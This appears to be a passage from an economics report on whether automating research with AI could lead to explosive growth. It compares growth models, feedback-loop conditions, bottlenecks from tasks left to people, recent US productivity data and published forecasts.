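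One reply concerns the social returns to research, which include its benefits to everyone. Competitors copy inventions and later researchers build on them, so a company earns only part of what its research is worth. Epoch AI agrees, and concludes that companies will have less reason to use AI for research. But this prediction doesn't tell us where AI would do the most good. If the social returns are much larger than the private ones, governments could raise growth by paying for more AI research than companies would choose.

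Epoch AI also acknowledges that the historical data may understate the effect of research. Under Bloom and colleagues' estimates, 1% more research raises output by about 0.3% in the long run, so the effect of labour is twice that of research instead of five times.

According to Epoch AI, the US spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, so a 1% increase in ordinary labour also costs about 20 times as much. The money that buys 1% more research labour would buy only 0.05% more ordinary labour, which would raise output by 0.03%. Spent on research, it would raise output by 0.12% on Epoch AI's figures, or by 0.3% on Bloom and colleagues'. These figures overstate research's advantage, because the extra researchers would also need equipment and the benefits would take decades to arrive. Still, an additional hour of AI labour can be worth more in research even if ordinary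 work is worth more in total.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* gives several reasons to expect early automation of AI research. AI researchers are expensive, few regulations protect their tasks, and AI companies know the work well and own the data for training AI to do it. Unlike surgeons, AI researchers can also try many ideas and keep the best, so an AI that often fails can still be useful if it is occasionally brilliant. But automating one small field early doesn't make research the largest source of value. That would depend on growth that feeds back into research.

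A comment on the same article objects that Epoch AI measures value only in economic output. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than its effect on GDP. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about health and clean energy. GDP counts spending on a medicine but doesn't directly count the extra years of life it provides, so a correct growth estimate can still leave out most of the benefit of faster medical research.

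The historical evidence favours Epoch AI's view of the total effect on GDP, at least while automation is partial. The estimate should therefore calculate AI's direct effect on output separately from its effect through faster research. An AI that helps an accountant finish a tax return sooner raises output directly, and that gain is not part of the research speed-up.

### What the productivity figures show so far

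Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

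Crediting AI research with that difference of 0.7 points would be a mistake. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT appeared and includes the pandemic. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment or use AI in ordinary work. TFP growth, which leaves out the effect of additional equipment, was no higher in 2025 than its long-run average.

Quarterly figures are also revised too much to reveal a small effect. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%, then lowered the estimate to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported in June. By August it was back at 0.8%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps Much More Than Expected In Q2* (2026). The second-quarter figure later rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. Annual figures can change too, because the Bureau also revises its estimates of hours worked. Lower estimates of hours in 2024 and 2025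 helped raise average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

If all research had become 1.41 times as fast and firms had used the results immediately, growth would be about 0.4 percentage points higher, which is less than some of these revisions. If research accounts for half of TFP growth and only 30% of research sped up, the effect would be 0.06 points, too small to detect in national data. The lack of a visible effect is therefore weak evidence against faster research, just as the recent rise in output per hour is weak evidence for it.

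A better test would compare industries whose research uses a lot of AI with similar industries whose research uses little, and follow their TFP for many years. It would also have to separate the effect of AI in research from the effect of AI in production, since the same industries may be early users of both.

### Forecasts from 2024 and 2026

The best-known 2024 forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differed by a factor of about ten. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with more optimistic readings of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24.

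The method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. It therefore counts cheaper production of existing goods and services, but not new ideas from faster research. The estimates of cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots and similar tools, so these forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

In early 2025, Inference Magazine forecast that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points a year to economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. Its growth model covers people delegating cognitive tasks to AI agents throughout the economy. Growth since then has been far below that range, although the forecast gave no exact date.

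Jones's simulations from May 2026 include both production and research. In one set, AI continues the pattern of automation since the 1950s. By the time growth in income per person rises from 2% to 3% a year, income is 38% above its old trend. This must take more than thirty years, because growth is at most one percentage point above its old rate until then. In the other set, machines improve at every task as fast as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by the mid-2050s at the latest.

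| Forecast | Extra growth in points a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Under 0.07 | TFP, from cheaper existing tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.07–1.24 | TFP, from cheaper existing tasks |
| Inference Magazine, 2025 | 3–9 | GDP, from agents in cognitive work |
| Jones, 2026, past pattern continues | 0.3–1.0 | Income per person, from production and research |
| Jones, 2026, all machines improve like chips | 2.7–11 | Income per person, from production and research |

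An average of these numbers would mean little, because they cover different sources of growth and different periods. A separate research effect can be added to Acemoglu's forecast, which leaves research out, but not to Jones's, which already includes it.

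## Judging whether partial automation can feed on itself

The calculation so far includes only the effect of faster research on TFP, but higher TFP can also speed up research. Better technology improves the machines that do research. For example, faster chips let an AI company run more agents. A richer economy can also afford more of those machines. Both feedback loops add to the one-way estimate, and they would lead to explosive growth if they were strong enough.

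The second loop works only if machines do part of the research. Suppose a speed-up of 1.41 raises TFP by 12% and output by 20%, as in the earlier example of a one-off gain. If people did all the research, the extra money would go into higher pay for the same number of researchers. But if machines take up a third of research budgets and their prices don't rise with wages, 20% more spending buys 20% more machines. At θ = 0, this raises research effort by about 6%. With a β of 3.1, that eventually adds another 2% to TFP. The resulting extra output buys a few more machines, which add another 0.4%, and so on. TFP ends up 14% higher instead of 12%.

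Each round in this example is about 18% as large as the one before, so the loop has a strength of 0.18. At a strength of 0.5, the rounds add up to about twice the first gain, and at 0.9, they add up to about ten times the first gain. Above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth keeps accelerating.

### Why the tasks left to people hold growth back

Aghion, Jones and Jones use Baumol's cost disease to explain why automation may not feed on itself even when it covers many tasks. Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of work whose productivity barely rises to take up a growing share of spending.

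Suppose half of a field's research budget pays for machine tasks that improve by 10% a year, and the other half pays for human tasks that improve by 0.5% (illustrative numbers). Progress per dollar grows by about 5% in the first year. But as the machine tasks get cheaper, a growing share of the budget goes to the human tasks. With bottlenecks of medium strength (θ = −1), growth in progress per dollar falls to 2.4% a year after 30 years and to 1.4% after 50, even though the machine tasks still improve by 10% a year.

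Growth can stay high if machines keep taking over human tasks. Charles Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that limit it. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

### Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti built both loops into a model of the American economy. A fixed share of output pays for research, which gets harder as ideas accumulate (β = 3). New ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people only slightly better. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. This raises output and therefore research spending, which leads to more new ideas.

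In this model, tasks strongly limit one another (θ is about −2.3). Research also needs the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI can't automate research ahead of everything else.

The model has a slow path based on private business since 1950 and a fast path based on the computer industry. Jones's May 2026 forecasts are based on the same two paths. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti found that output on the slow path would be 4% higher by 2040 than without any acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They have since revised the numbers. The table compares their March version with slides Jones presented in May.

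| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow path: income above its old trend in 2040 | 3% | 4% |
| Slow path: income above its old trend in 2060 | 13% | 15% |
| Fast path: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Fast path: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Fast path: income in 2040 compared with its old trend | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

In the March version, income on the fast path becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model must stop being usable before then. The fast path starts in 2020, and with the May numbers, growth would already be about 6% a year. Actual growth is far lower, so if this path describes the future at all, it must begin later.

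The strength of the loop explains why the two paths differ so much. In words, the formula is:

*loop strength = (1 ÷ β) × (gain to people + income ratio × gain to machines)*

The two gains are the percentages by which people and machines improve at their tasks when ideas increase by 1%. The income ratio is the machines' share of income divided by the people's share, and is about 0.57 in the long run. On the slow path, the gains are 0.5 for people and 4.13 for machines, which gives a strength of 0.95. On the fast path, the gain for machines is 9.96 and the strength is 2.06.

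A strength of 0.95 is just below the line. If the population grows by 1% a year, growth on the slow path eventually approaches 19% a year, but extremely slowly. At a strength of 0.8, it would level off at 4%. The name "slow path" therefore refers to growth over the next several decades, not to the eventual rate.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that uses the pace of automation:

*loop strength ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%*

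The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5% is Jones and Tonetti's assumption for how much people's own productivity improves each year, and the 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. The slow path has an automation rate of 1.7%, and explosive growth would need 1.75%. The factor of 1.43 depends on θ. If θ were −1, the factor would be 2, and an automation rate of 1.7% would give a strength of 1.3, well into the explosive range.

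A few hundredths of a percentage point in a number that ChatGPT estimated determine whether growth explodes or accelerates very slowly. If ChatGPT overstated the past pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines' and people's yearly improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The slow path's forecast is more robust for the next few decades than for the long run. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about whether machines eventually do every task, and the resulting paths were indistinguishable for 75 years.

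### A condition for explosive growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research and production become automated together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

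A simplified version of this condition, with three kinds of research and a constant number of researchers, shows how the parts fit together:

*loop strength = f₁ ÷ β₁ + f₂ ÷ β₂ + f₃ ÷ (0.6 × β₃)*

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for AI software, computer chips and everything else. Each *f* is the share of research tasks done by AI or by other machines that improve along with software and chips. This excludes tools such as microscopes. If θ is 0, 1% more machine power raises research effort by *f* percent. Dividing that increase by β gives the resulting progress, allowing for research getting harder.

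Progress then has to increase the amount of research that machines do. If software becomes 1% more efficient, or chips become 1% better for the same money, laboratories get 1% more machine research per dollar. Progress in everything else contributes by raising economic output. A 1% rise in total factor productivity (TFP) raises output by about 1.7% once firms have invested in more equipment (1 ÷ 0.6), and laboratories can then spend about 1.7% more on machines.

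Bloom and colleagues' estimates give a β of 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. For software, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of 1 ÷ β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and the table uses 1.9.

| Kind of research | Loop strength if machines did all of it | Automation share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI software alone | 1.9 | 53% |
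| Chips alone | 5.0 | 20% |
| Everything else alone | 0.5 | Not possible |
| All three equally | 7.4 | 13% |

Automating 20% of chip research is enough for automation to feed on itself because 0.2 × 5 is 1, and automating 13% of all research is enough because 0.13 × 7.4 is about 1. With the lower estimate for software, the required share for all three rises to 15%.

These thresholds are low mostly because β for chips is low, and it may not stay low, since chip makers are working with ever smaller structures. If β for chips were 1 instead of 0.2, machines would have to do 29% of all research, or all of chip research, before growth became explosive.

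In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues let AI do all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity (infinite output) within six years. The simplified formula gives a strength of about 2.2 for this case, most of it from software.

The 5% can still matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of the return to software research, which is the same 1 ÷ β, including one of 0.83 from computer chess. At that value, full automation of software research wouldn't be enough by itself, but adding 5% of chip research and 5% of everything else would raise the loop strength to 1.1.

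### Why the two models disagree

In one model, growth explodes only after a strong feedback loop has run for decades, while in the other, the threshold is an automation share that seems very small. Most of the difference comes from bottlenecks. The simplified formula has no strong ones, because at θ = 0 more machine power can always make up for scarce human work. If machines do 13% of the tasks, doubling their power raises research effort by 9%, and each further doubling raises it by another 9%.

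At θ = −1, perfect machines doing 13% of the tasks would make research only 1.3 times as fast, and the loop would then stop. It would restart only if machines took over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough.

How fast the share of tasks left to people must fall depends on β. Suppose a constant number of researchers works with perfect machines, again at θ = −1. Halving the share then makes research four times as fast. To keep growth from slowing when β is 3.1, research has to become 8.6 times as fast each time TFP doubles. The share must therefore fall to about a third of its size with each doubling, and faster than that for growth to accelerate. In chip research, where β is 0.2, it has to fall by only 7% each time chip density doubles.

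At Jones and Tonetti's automation rate of 1.7% a year, the human share takes 65 years to fall to a third. Anyone who expects an explosion within a decade must assume that automation will be many times faster than it has been since 1950, at least in research that feeds back into machines. They must also assume that software and chip research will be as productive as in the past, and that factories can quickly increase chip production as a richer economy spends more on it. Jones and Tonetti's slow path assumes that AI will take over tasks at about the historical pace, and that AI research can't advance faster than the rest of the economy.

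That second assumption is the hardest to defend. AI already does a large part of the work at AI companies but very little in kindergartens or on building sites. Davidson and colleagues treat sectors separately, which fits this unevenness better.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the assumption about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once machines do all the essential tasks, human work no longer limits growth, so the value of θ for human work no longer matters.

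This case depends mostly on the robots. Bayesian Investor infers their progress from AI's gains on computer-based tasks and from demonstrations of dexterity, but neither shows that a robot can rewire an old building reliably and cheaply. Even on this view, other limits such as energy would remain after 2030.

People may keep doing some tasks without holding back the machine economy. Making robots, for example, doesn't require anyone to care for dementia patients. But if people keep wanting human care, they will spend more of their income on it as manufactured goods get cheaper. Measured growth could then slow even while the production of robots and chips grows rapidly.

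*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces most of the disagreement to bottlenecks. AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's early numbers a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

Computers are evidence for strong bottlenecks. Jones points out that a phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a device of the early 1970s, yet income from computers makes up less than 5% of the American economy. If more computing could easily have replaced everything else, people would have spent a much larger share of their income on it.

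Tadepalli objects to simpler explosion models that count all research labour in a single unit. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Davidson and colleagues' newer model partly avoids this problem by representing automation task by task, but at θ = 0 a large number of machines can still make up for the tasks they can't do.

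### Fast growth that later fades

Growth could also be very fast for a while without exploding. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* makes this argument with a 2023 model by Davidson, in which the computing power of the largest AI training run determines how many tasks AI can do. The original model assumes that AI eventually does every task, but the modified version limits how many it can ever do, because laws may reserve some work for people and customers may prefer a human. Doors have opened automatically for decades, for example, but expensive buildings still employ doormen.

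| Most that AI can ever automate | Peak growth of world output per year | Years with growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | From 2037, without end |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 20% | 6% | None |

The model's dates and growth rates are no longer useful as forecasts, because it is several years old, started from zero automation and assumes that computing power translates into automated tasks. The pattern it shows is still informative. Without full automation, growth always falls back eventually, but the fast period lasts for decades if the ceiling on automation is high.

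Another variation makes some tasks much harder, but not impossible, to automate. If 30% of the tasks need a billion times more computing power than the original model assumes, growth peaks at 35% a year, and full automation comes 24 years after growth first passes 10%. In some versions growth peaks before full automation, so the most disruptive years could come while people still do part of the work.

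Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always keep a small share of the tasks, growth accelerates for generations and then sinks to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Output can still rise a lot before then. By their formula, if machines did 95% of the economy's tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be 3.6 times as high, and higher still if workers moved into the remaining 5%.

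A 3.6-fold increase adds about 2.6% a year to growth if it is spread over 50 years, and about 14% a year if it is spread over ten. The two models can therefore imply the same gain from partial automation and still differ completely on whether it looks explosive. With milder bottlenecks (θ = −1), the same automation would raise output 20-fold, enough to add 16% a year for two decades.

An estimate that rules out explosive growth because of bottlenecks therefore omits a possibility that matters for planning over the next thirty years. But growth would be this fast only if AI took over most of the economy's tasks within a few decades, including much of the physical work. Automating a modest part of research wouldn't be enough. If automation is capped at 20%, growth never reaches 10% even in this optimistic model.

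### AI research with a fixed number of chips

The technological loop is shortest in AI research, because the AI it produces does some of the research. Researchers call a self-sustaining acceleration in this field a software intelligence explosion if it needs no additional chips or people. It would speed up progress in AI, but the rest of the economy would still have its own bottlenecks.

In Tadepalli's model of such an explosion, people always keep some research tasks, but their share shrinks as AI improves. Progress can still accelerate without limit if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing power. Doing a task better with the same computing power counts as a gain in efficiency.

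Greater AI efficiency can't substitute for automating more research tasks, or vice versa. If AI became infinitely efficient but could do only half the tasks, the tasks left to people would limit the gain. With Tadepalli's central value for bottlenecks (θ of about −0.6), research would be at most 5.9 times as productive as with people alone. If AI could instead do every task but didn't become more efficient, a company with 100 researchers and enough chips to run agents that do the work of another 900 would have the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. That would be a large one-time gain, but progress would slow again as research got harder.

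Each condition becomes a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency:

*efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort*

Tadepalli estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, based mainly on the falling computing cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of science questions. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so each doubling of staff has brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency.

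For capability:

*capability return = yearly shrinkage of the human share ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)*

Here σ equals 1 ÷ (1 − θ) and is another way of expressing the bottleneck parameter θ. Stronger bottlenecks make σ smaller, so the human share has to shrink faster.

Nobody has a complete record of which AI research tasks are automated, so Tadepalli infers how fast the human share is shrinking from METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes in half its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI couldn't do before. Software accounts for 46% of the growth in the time horizon, and more computing power for the rest. With a fixed number of chips, the human share would therefore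 shrink by about 69% a year, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

That pace is about forty times Jones and Tonetti's 1.7% a year for the whole economy. The two figures describe very different work, since METR's tests cover software and research tasks that people do at a computer. But the gap shows why people studying AI laboratories and people studying seventy years of American business can use similar equations and reach such different conclusions.

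Because the estimates are so uncertain, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so AI progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Estimates of efficiency growth also vary the most, by about a factor of ten. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

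The capability return may be lower than these results suggest, because agents do worse at work than on tests. Between March and October 2026, the failure rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks fell at an annual rate of about 46%. If the human share of AI research shrank at that rate, and software again accounted for 46% of the progress, the capability return would be only about 0.8, which is below the threshold. This comparison is crude, since the mix of delegated tasks may have changed.

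Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. The 49% would probably be lower if it included the computing power for experiments and for training new models, which Cunningham and colleagues also list as possible bottlenecks.

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If labour can replace computing power, as their estimate from raw computing power implies, a company with a fixed number of chips could keep speeding up its research by adding AI labour, and an explosion would depend mainly on efficiency and capability. If it can't, as their estimate from large experiments implies, adding AI labour would soon stop helping, and the number of chips would limit the pace of research unless AI found ways to learn as much from smaller or fewer experiments.

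*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds the evidence on computing power mixed. It concludes that as of September 2026, the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.
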